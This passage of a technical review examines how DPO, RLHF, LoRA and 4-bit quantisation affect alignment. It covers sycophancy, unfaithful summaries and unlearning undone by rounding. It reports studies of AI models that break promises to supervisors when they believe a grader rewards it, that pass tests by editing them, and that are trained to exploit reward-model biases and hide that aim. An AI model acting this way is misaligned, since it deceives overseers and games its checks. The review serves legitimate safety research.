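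DPO can also fail to change a model's behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use it on a 1-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model, none of which stopped the model complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the implicit reward ranked almost every training pair correctly, but the model's freely generated replies did not change. The paper attributes the failures to a small dataset and a strong prior tendency to comply. There was no RLHF run for comparison, but the case is a good reason to test the replies a model generates rather than rely on training statistics.

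### Where developers use DPO now

The open recipes that researchers have studied most closely use DPO for preference training. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used it for both Tülu 3 (2024) and OLMo 3 (2025), before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DPO therefore replaces RLHF in these models, but not all reinforcement learning.

Some developers use DPO to avoid the expense of online reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps generating new attempts during training. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent, a model that carries out long investigations in many steps. After supervised fine-tuning, the model attempted each task several times, and its developers paired the two best attempts with the two worst. They then trained it with DPO on about 21,000 such pairs.

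Outsiders know less about how the largest commercial developers train their models. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO, but this does not establish what OpenAI and Anthropic do today. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 have become the main test cases because their developers released the data and a copy of the model after each stage, so anyone can measure what DPO changed.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

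Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and had the user object to each answer in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proved the answer wrong. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after the later reinforcement learning.

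The preference data contained no obvious cause. Only 4% of the examples had more than one exchange, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of about 260,000. None of those 11 showed a model giving in to a false objection.

The cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. For nearly half the pairs, the developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write the chosen response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the rejected one. The idea is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if neither is excellent. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when a user objected. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophantic agreement rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

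DPO's implicit reward may explain this. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the log of how much more probable a response is under the first model than under the second. Training then favours whatever distinguishes the first model's responses from the second's, which can include sycophancy even if no single example shows it.

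Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 versions of OLMo 3 with different pairs of writers. The log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. However, larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect a general gap in capability. Neither this test nor the label swap fully separates the effect of sycophancy from that of capability. Swapping the labels is also impractical as a remedy because it trains a model to prefer the weaker writer's answers.

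Six other losses that contrast good and bad responses (KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO) raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did from the same starting model and data. Supervised training on the chosen responses alone raised it less than half as much as DPO did. A difference in tuning is unlikely to explain this pattern, since all seven contrastive losses increased sycophancy.

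Tülu 3 gives the clearest evidence that the way preference pairs are made affects sycophancy. Its developers had a GPT model judge responses from a large pool of models, so no single model supplied all the chosen or all the rejected responses. Sycophantic agreement fell slightly during its official DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues used the same prompts and starting model but had the two Qwen models write the responses, DPO more than doubled the rate of sycophantic agreement. Developers can reduce the risk by drawing both chosen and rejected responses from many models, or from models that are about equally sycophantic.

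Blank and colleagues used the model's internal activations to find the pairs most closely linked to the change in behaviour, but removing 60,000 of them had little effect. A random 75,000 pairs were enough to reproduce the full increase, so the signal seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset.

### Sycophancy from human preferences

RLHF can also make a model sycophantic more directly. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people often preferred a sycophantic response to a correct one. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to reward agreement itself, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this effect from the comparisons through the reward model to the policy, and notes that earlier work often left unclear whether the reward model, the training algorithm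 or the combination caused the sycophancy.

Blank and colleagues found that the same route could not explain their result. Agreement with the user appeared in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. If anything, the OLMo 3 data discouraged open agreement with falsehoods, yet the model became more sycophantic.

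None of this establishes that either method makes models more sycophantic than the other does. A model trained with DPO on people's biased choices would learn from the same labels as an RLHF reward model. A reward model trained on the Qwen pairs would use the same Bradley-Terry loss as DPO and might pick up the same difference between the writers. Blank and colleagues did not include PPO and studied only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

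Comparisons between DPO and supervised fine-tuning can also give the opposite result. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four small models to the opinions of 13 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people on low incomes. Each preference pair contained a reply arguing for the group's most common survey answer and a reply arguing for another answer. DPO and supervised fine-tuning used the same data and matching LoRA settings. DPO reproduced the groups' opinions better in 83% of cases and changed the models' advice-giving style less. Supervised fine-tuning made all 52 adapted models more direct, by over a point on a five-point scale, whereas DPO barely changed directness.

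This is probably because the same model wrote both replies in each pair in this study. The replies differed in opinion but little in general style, so DPO had little style to learn from the contrast, while supervised training copied the style as well. In the OLMo 3 data, different models wrote the two replies, and DPO learned the differences between them.

The opinions also affected behaviour on unrelated questions. Models adapted to Democrats' opinions tended to become more validating towards people seeking personal advice, and models adapted to Republicans' opinions less so. Zhao and colleagues warn that this may not be sycophancy, because a model that has learned a group's views on family obligations may judge a family dispute differently. They trained each adapter only once and did not test RLHF.

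### Summaries that change the source

A truthful assistant should also report accurately what a document claims, even if the claim is wrong. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for their central claim, which the tested models accepted in one version and rejected in the other. They asked the models to summarise both versions and measured how much less often the summaries reported the rejected claim faithfully than the accepted one. They still counted a summary as faithful if it stated the claim and then added a separate disclaimer.

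This gap widened at the DPO stage in both model families, but the pattern was quite different from that for sycophancy:

| Model | Sycophantic agreement, before and after DPO | Faithfulness gap, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 12% → 32% | 5.0 → 11.3 points |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | Slight fall | 6.3 → 26.1 points |

Tülu 3's preference pairs did not seem to worsen sycophancy, but they were associated with the larger loss of faithfulness. A developer who tested only one of these behaviours could easily misjudge a dataset.

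DPO also made the changes harder for a reader to notice. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 reported the claim faithfully 90.9% of the time before DPO and 36.3% afterwards. The share of cases in which it stated the opposite of the document's claim, without any sign of the change, rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Hedged summaries, which at least hint at disagreement, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

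The preference data again seem to account for much of the problem. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated the DPO stage on their own model, using pairs in which the faithful summary of an unwelcome claim was preferred, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They also found that the Tülu 3 reward model ranked the faithful summary higher in 97.4% of pairs on matters of opinion but only 78.6% on sensitive claims. Its preference for faithful summaries was therefore weakest on the claims that the models summarised least faithfully.

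Supervised fine-tuning had already produced 40–45% of the final gap in Zahraei and colleagues' own training runs, so DPO was the largest contributor but not the only one. They say they have not separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the data. RLHF with the same preferences might have the same effect, and testing this would require models trained by both methods on identical data.

### Reward-seeking

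A well-behaved model may have learned what its developers want, or only what its grader rewards. Its behaviour is the same in either case for as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the difference. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its actions depend on its beliefs about what a grader rewards, and they measure this by changing those beliefs:

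1. Write thousands of fictional documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour and some other party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. Give both copies the same task. A reward-seeking model follows the grader in both cases.

The documents never show an AI acting on these preferences, so the model cannot simply imitate them.

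They applied this to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
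|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended largely on whether it thought the grader wanted honesty. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial choices of programming style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

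Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that passed programming tests by editing them. On one style choice, the original model shifted by an average of 33 points and the cheating version by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

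The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The run was meant to improve capabilities rather than match human preferences, so it does not show that RLHF with a learned reward model has the same effect. The main experiments also do not include a DPO-trained model.

The nearest evidence about DPO comes from a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing odd biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favouring responses that recommend films. They then used DPO on pairs in which the preferred response exploited more of these biases. The model also exploited five biases that they had left out of the DPO data. Supervised training on the high-reward responses did not generalise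 in this way. Further DPO trained the model to hide its aim, and attempts to get it to reveal that aim then almost always failed.

DPO can therefore teach a model to please a grader if the preferred responses in the training pairs do so. This result is weak evidence about ordinary DPO, because Sheshadri and colleagues chose both the beliefs and the pairs to produce the behaviour and did not run reinforcement learning on the same data for comparison.

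In offline DPO, the policy does not try out responses and see how they score, so it has less opportunity to learn what a grader rewards. But a reward model or language-model judge often ranks the pairs, and the policy may learn that grader's preferences. Iterative and online DPO are closer to reinforcement learning because a grader keeps scoring the policy's own responses. DPO may also affect later training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that keeping a model close to its reference during offline training can worsen reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the grader, once online training begins.

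No published experiment seems to test reward-seeking under DPO and RLHF on equal terms, and one is needed. Researchers could train copies of one model with offline DPO, online DPO and PPO, using the same prompts and judge but tuning each method separately. They could then change the copies' beliefs about the judge at several points in training, and compare copies that had reached the same quality.

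## Using the three methods together

A developer with one consumer graphics card can combine all three methods by storing the model in 4 bits, training a low-rank adapter on top of it and using DPO as the loss. The memory savings add up because each method cuts a different part of the memory use. The combination is less certain to preserve quality and safety, since the adapter is trained on rounded weights and later rounding can undo part of its training.

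### QLoRA and the NF4 format

QLoRA keeps the frozen weights in 4 bits and trains a 16-bit LoRA adapter on top of them. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU. For each weight matrix, a training step works as follows:

1. The program expands the 4-bit weights to 16 bits.
2. It multiplies the layer's input by the expanded matrix and adds the adapter's output.
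3. In the backward pass it expands the weights again to pass the gradient on to the layers below.
4. It computes weight gradients only for A and B, and the optimiser updates only those.

QLoRA never changes the 4-bit weights, so it needs no gradient for the rounding, unlike quantisation-aware training. Expanding the weights to higher precision adds work to every step, so 4-bit storage saves memory but not time.

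The storage format, NF4 (4-bit NormalFloat), relies on a trained model's weights roughly following a bell curve. It takes its 16 levels from the quantiles of a bell curve, so that each level represents about the same number of weights. On an evenly spaced grid, the outer levels would represent very few weights. The NF4 levels are scaled to run from −1 to 1, and one of them is exactly zero. Neighbouring levels are about 0.08 apart near zero and about 0.3 apart at the ends.

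To store a block, the program divides each weight by the largest absolute value in the block and picks the nearest level. For the four weights used earlier to explain rounding, the largest is 0.70:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.70 | Nearest NF4 level | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.171 | 0.161 | 0.113 |
| −0.33 | −0.471 | −0.525 | −0.368 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.700 |
| −0.04 | −0.057 | −0.091 | −0.064 |

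With NF4, the errors on this block add up to about 0.07, compared with 0.09 on the even grid. Across models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues also measured a lower mean perplexity with NF4 (27.4) than with 4-bit integers (34.3) or the best 4-bit floating-point format (29.5).

Each block of 64 weights has a scaling constant, which would add 0.5 bits per weight if stored in 32 bits. QLoRA therefore quantises the constants too, a step called *double quantisation*. It stores them in 8 bits, in groups of 256 that share one 32-bit constant, which cuts the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight. At 4.127 bits per weight, the example model takes 4.1 GB.

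### How much quality QLoRA loses

Results from 2023 suggested that QLoRA performs about as well as 16-bit LoRA. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on two instruction datasets and tested their knowledge with MMLU. The average score was 53.0% for 16-bit LoRA and 53.1% for QLoRA. QLoRA's average was 52.2% when it used ordinary 4-bit floating point instead of NF4.

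MMLU is a weak test of fine-tuning for the largest models. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 63.4% with no fine-tuning and 63.9% after QLoRA training on the better dataset, so a model that learned little from fine-tuning would have scored about the same. The direct comparison with full fine-tuning used smaller, older T5 models. QLoRA matched full fine-tuning at up to 3 billion parameters. At 11 billion, it scored 60.9 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 62.0 for full fine-tuning. Dettmers and colleagues say they did not establish parity at 33 or 65 billion parameters.

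QLoRA's chat model, Guanaco, became well known for reaching 99.3% of ChatGPT's score after 24 hours of training on one GPU. GPT-4 judged the responses to only 80 prompts, and the margin of error was over four percentage points. GPT-4 also agreed only weakly with people on individual answers.

Recent work still finds little or no gap in accuracy between LoRA and QLoRA. *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (2026) reports 80.2% for LoRA and 79.5% for QLoRA on arithmetic with a Llama model. Poor settings lowered accuracy far more than 4-bit storage did. When the learning rate for B was 2,000 times that for A, starting A with large random values lowered accuracy from about 71% to below 5% with both methods. However, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the effect of quantisation error as noticeable at 4 bits.

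### Starting the adapter so that it offsets the rounding

An ordinary adapter starts at zero, so a QLoRA run begins from the rounded model, errors included. Several methods instead give the adapter starting values that cancel part of the error. Guo, Greengard and colleagues (2023), in *LQ-LoRA*, do this by splitting each original matrix W into a quantised part Q and a low-rank part:

1. Find the low-rank matrix closest to W − Q, with Q starting at zero.
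2. Subtract it from W and quantise the remainder, which becomes the new Q.
3. Repeat until the total error stops falling.

Training then freezes Q and continues from the low-rank part. LoftQ alternates between the same two steps. *CLoQ* (Deng, 2025) uses calibration text to choose the starting adapter that best preserves each layer's behaviour, and reports the largest gains at 2 bits.

A low-rank correction cannot remove most of the error if the error resembles random noise. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random noise, the 16 largest rank-1 components account for less than 2% of the total squared error. These methods therefore seem most useful below 4 bits, where rounding does more damage and ordinary QLoRA starts from a worse model. Guo and colleagues compressed a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 2.85 bits per weight, including the adapter, and report that it performed respectably compared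 with the 16-bit original.

### A complete low-cost alignment run

Suppose a developer has a set of preference pairs and an 8-billion-parameter model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. The developer stores the model in NF4, adds a rank-16 adapter to every weight matrix and trains with DPO.

The DPO loss needs the log-probability of each response under both the policy and the reference model. In this set-up, a weight matrix in the two models is:

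policy: Q(W) + (α/r)BA

reference: Q(W)

B starts at zero, so the policy and the reference model are identical at the first step. Training changes only A and B, so the quantised weights Q(W) remain the reference model throughout, and the program doesn't need a second copy. For each preference pair, it runs both responses with the adapter switched off to get the reference log-probabilities, then again with it on to get the policy's.

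This works only if the adapter starts at zero. With LQ-LoRA or LoftQ, switching the adapter off leaves only Q, a worse model than the one training started from. The developer then has to keep a frozen copy of the starting adapter or compute the reference log-probabilities before training. The same applies if the developer also used an adapter for supervised fine-tuning, because switching off both adapters would restore the model from before that stage.

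Another consequence is that the reference is the 4-bit model, not the 16-bit original. If rounding has already weakened the model's refusals, DPO's pull towards the reference preserves that weakness.

The memory sum for the example model is:

| Set-up | Stored weights | Gradients and optimiser | Total before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO, all weights | 64 GB | 224 GB | 288 GB |
| DPO, all weights | 32 GB | 112 GB | 144 GB |
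| Supervised full fine-tuning | 16 GB | 112 GB | 128 GB |
| DPO, rank-16 adapter, 16-bit base | 16.1 GB | 0.6 GB | 16.7 GB |
| DPO, rank-16 adapter, 4-bit base | 4.2 GB | 0.6 GB | 4.8 GB |

The last row is a sixtieth of the first, but a real run needs somewhat more memory. Dettmers and colleagues measured 5.0 GB for the 4-bit weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with the 3.6 GB that 4.127 bits per weight would give. Activations also take up memory. For one text of 512 tokens, the gradients passing between layers took 567 MB, or 18 MB when the program recomputed intermediate results. DPO also has to score every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a pair of 1,000-token texts and a vocabulary of 128,000, those scores take up 1 GB in 32 bits unless the program handles them in parts. The run should still fit easily on a 24 GB consumer card.

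Little of this memory saving comes from DPO. PPO can use the same techniques. Its policy, critic and reward model can be three adapters on one 4-bit base, and its reference model can be that base with the adapters turned off. By the same arithmetic, this would need about 5.6 GB before activations. DPO's main advantages are then that it generates no text during training and has fewer settings to tune.

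### Merging an adapter into weights it was not trained on

After training, the safest choice is to keep the 4-bit base and the adapter as they are, because the training loss was computed on that model. A developer who wants a single 16-bit file has two options, which give different models.

Suppose the 4-bit format stores a weight of 0.12 as 0.10, and the adapter adds 0.03. During training the layer used 0.13. Adding the adapter to the expanded 4-bit weights also gives 0.13, but the file grows to 16 GB and still contains the rounding errors. Adding it to the original weights gives 0.15 and removes the rounding errors, which may help. But if the adapter learned 0.02 of its 0.03 to offset the rounding, the merged weight includes that correction twice. This always happens with LQ-LoRA or LoftQ, because the adapter contains the correction from the start.

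No published study seems to have measured how much the mismatch matters when an adapter trained on NF4 weights is merged into the original weights. A developer who does this should therefore repeat the safety tests on the merged model.

Merging into 16-bit weights can change behaviour even without this mismatch. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained adapters to stop two models from sycophantically changing their answers after hints such as "I believe the answer is B". When they merged the adapters into 16-bit weights, the results of 48 of the 51 trained versions changed by more than a tolerance they had set in advance.

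### Changes that rounding erases

Quantising a merged model can erase small changes from alignment training, because each weight is rounded to the nearest level on the format's grid. Suppose a 4-bit grid has a step of 0.1 and training moves a weight from 0.12 to 0.14. Both values round to 0.1, so the change is lost. If training had moved the weight to 0.16, it would have rounded to 0.2. A weight that starts exactly on a level has to move by at least half a step, 0.05, or the change disappears. An 8-bit grid over the same range has steps about a sixteenth as large, so the move from 0.12 to 0.14 would shift the weight by three levels.

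But rounding does not always erase small changes. If the weights start at arbitrary points between levels 0.1 apart, a change of 0.01 carries about one weight in ten past a midpoint, and rounding moves each of those by a full 0.1. The average change is still 0.01, but with a lot of noise. The change is lost completely only if the weights already sit exactly on the levels, as they do when a developer merges an adapter back into a model released in the same format.

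In the Abacus.AI study *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured this on a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. In the usual 16-bit format, a weight has to change by about 0.2–0.4% of its size to reach the next value the format can store. Most of the adapter's changes were much smaller, so only 2.6% of the weights changed when they merged it. The change that survived was 34% as large as the trained one and pointed in a rather different direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.26. When they merged the same adapter into NVIDIA's mixed 8-bit and 4-bit release, 7% of the change survived, and none of the 4-bit weights changed.

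Their remedy is to round the sum of base and adapter at every training step, so that the loss is always computed on the weights they will release. They compared this with an ordinary adapter trained on the same data and merged afterwards. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the original model scored 63.3% in their set-up, the ordinary merged adapter 63.5% and the merge-aware one 69.1%. Both adapters changed the released weights by the same amount. However, the comparison doesn't include a score for the ordinary adapter before merging, and they also simulated the serving software's 8-bit arithmetic in the merge-aware run, so rounding may not account for the whole gap.

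An adapter can also lose strength when it is kept separate. Sandha and colleagues found that, on a smaller model, the serving software applied a separate adapter at only 0.4 to 0.5 of its strength because it added the adapter's correction to outputs it had already rounded.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-QLoRA*, show that merging an adapter into 4-bit weights can greatly reduce accuracy. They trained an adapter on an 8-billion-parameter Llama in NVFP4 to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Accuracy was 93.0%, but fell to 55.6% when they added the adapter to the weights and rounded the result back to NVFP4. Training with the rounding in place cut the drop in accuracy to at most 0.2 points. Their own method trains only the scale of each block and leaves the 4-bit numbers unchanged, so merging changes nothing. On this model, each training step used about a quarter of the resources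 needed to train with fully rounded weights.

Both studies measured task performance. Rounding would affect a safety change of the same size in the same way, and a developer would be less likely to notice if the change were lost, because the merged model would behave like the original.

### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

The clearest case of quantisation undoing a safety-related change is in *unlearning*, further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, trained models to forget the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles. With methods also designed to preserve the model's general ability, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Quantising to 8 bits made little difference. On the news articles,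 GPTQ and AWQ did no better than plain rounding.

In one case, quantising a model to 4 bits after unlearning reversed most of the forgetting. The model's continuations of passages from the books had an overlap score of 13 with the real text at full precision and 76 at 4 bits. The 4-bit model without unlearning scored 85.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. To protect the model's other abilities, researchers use learning rates of about 0.00001 or less, so quantisation rounds many weights to the same values as before unlearning. One unlearning method, negative preference optimisation, adapts the DPO loss to use only rejected responses. DPO on all weights often uses even lower learning rates, such as the 0.0000005 in a run described earlier, so quantisation might undo its effects too. But audits of quantised models have found no general return to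 behaviour from before safety training, so the result for unlearning does not carry over directly to DPO.

Larger updates help unlearning survive quantisation, but they can make the model worse at other tasks. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but trained only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted knowledge. Book text then mostly stayed forgotten after quantisation to 4 bits. With one unlearning method, though, the model's score on TruthfulQA fell from 35.1% to 0.2%, even before quantisation.

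LoRA might also help unlearning survive rounding, because it uses higher learning rates and concentrates the change. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to make Llama-2-7B unlearn the same texts, merged them into the 16-bit weights and then rounded to 4 bits. With one method, the overlap with the books was 17 before and after rounding. However, the models in which they trained all the weights did not recover their knowledge either. No measure of remembered text in those models rose by more than 1.4 points at 4 bits, and most fell. The study shows that some adapter-based unlearning is stable, but it does not reproduce the problem that LoRA was supposed to solve. Some of the fully trained models had also forgotten much less before rounding than those in the 2024 study.

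*KUDA* (2026) unlearns by altering the model's internal representations of the unwanted knowledge, and finds that this knowledge does not consistently return when the model is quantised to 8 or 4 bits. *DurableUn* (2026) finds that unlearned knowledge does return when the adapter itself is rounded to 4 bits on an NF4 base. The method that unlearned most effectively at full precision was the most fragile. Merged NF4 models behaved differently. An unlearning audit therefore applies only to the format tested.

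### DPO through an adapter and DPO on all weights

Few studies compare these two directly, and those that do are small. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning in training that includes DPO, but it uses GPT-2 and tests paraphrase detection and sonnet writing. *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026) runs DPO on LoRA and QLoRA models, but to classify texts about mental health. Neither study shows whether an 8-billion-parameter assistant would refuse requests or flatter users to the same degree in both cases.

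The results for reinforcement learning at rank 1 give some reason to expect that a small adapter has enough capacity for DPO, since a preference label also carries at most one bit. A dataset of 170,000 pairs has at most 170,000 bits of labels, and even a rank-1 adapter on the example model can store millions. The argument is weaker for DPO than for reinforcement learning, where the policy generates its own responses and only the reward brings in new information. In offline DPO the responses often come from other models, and the policy can learn those models' behaviours too, as it did with sycophancy in OLMo 3. A small adapter may learn more or less of this behaviour than full training does. In the experiments on insecure code, LoRA caused more misbehaviour than full fine-tuning, which is a reason to test this instead of assuming that a smaller update has smaller side effects.

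### Combinations that lack a safety test

The nearest thing to a safety study of the whole combination is *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, in which Zhang and colleagues compared LoRA, QLoRA and DPO as rival ways to weaken and restore refusal. Several combinations that developers can easily use seem to have no published safety test:

- DPO through an adapter on a 4-bit base, compared with DPO or PPO on all the weights of the same 16-bit model.
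- An adapter trained with DPO on NF4 weights and then merged into the original 16-bit weights.
- DPO with an adapter that starts by offsetting the rounding error.
- A DPO-trained and an RLHF-trained copy of one model, both quantised to 4 bits afterwards, to see which keeps more of its safety training.

The first and second could share one experiment. Researchers could train one model with each method on the same preference pairs, tune the learning rates separately, and measure refusal, over-refusal and sycophancy before and after every merge or rounding step. The adapter runs would need only about 5 GB of memory before activations, so most of the expense would come from the full fine-tuning and PPO runs needed for comparison.
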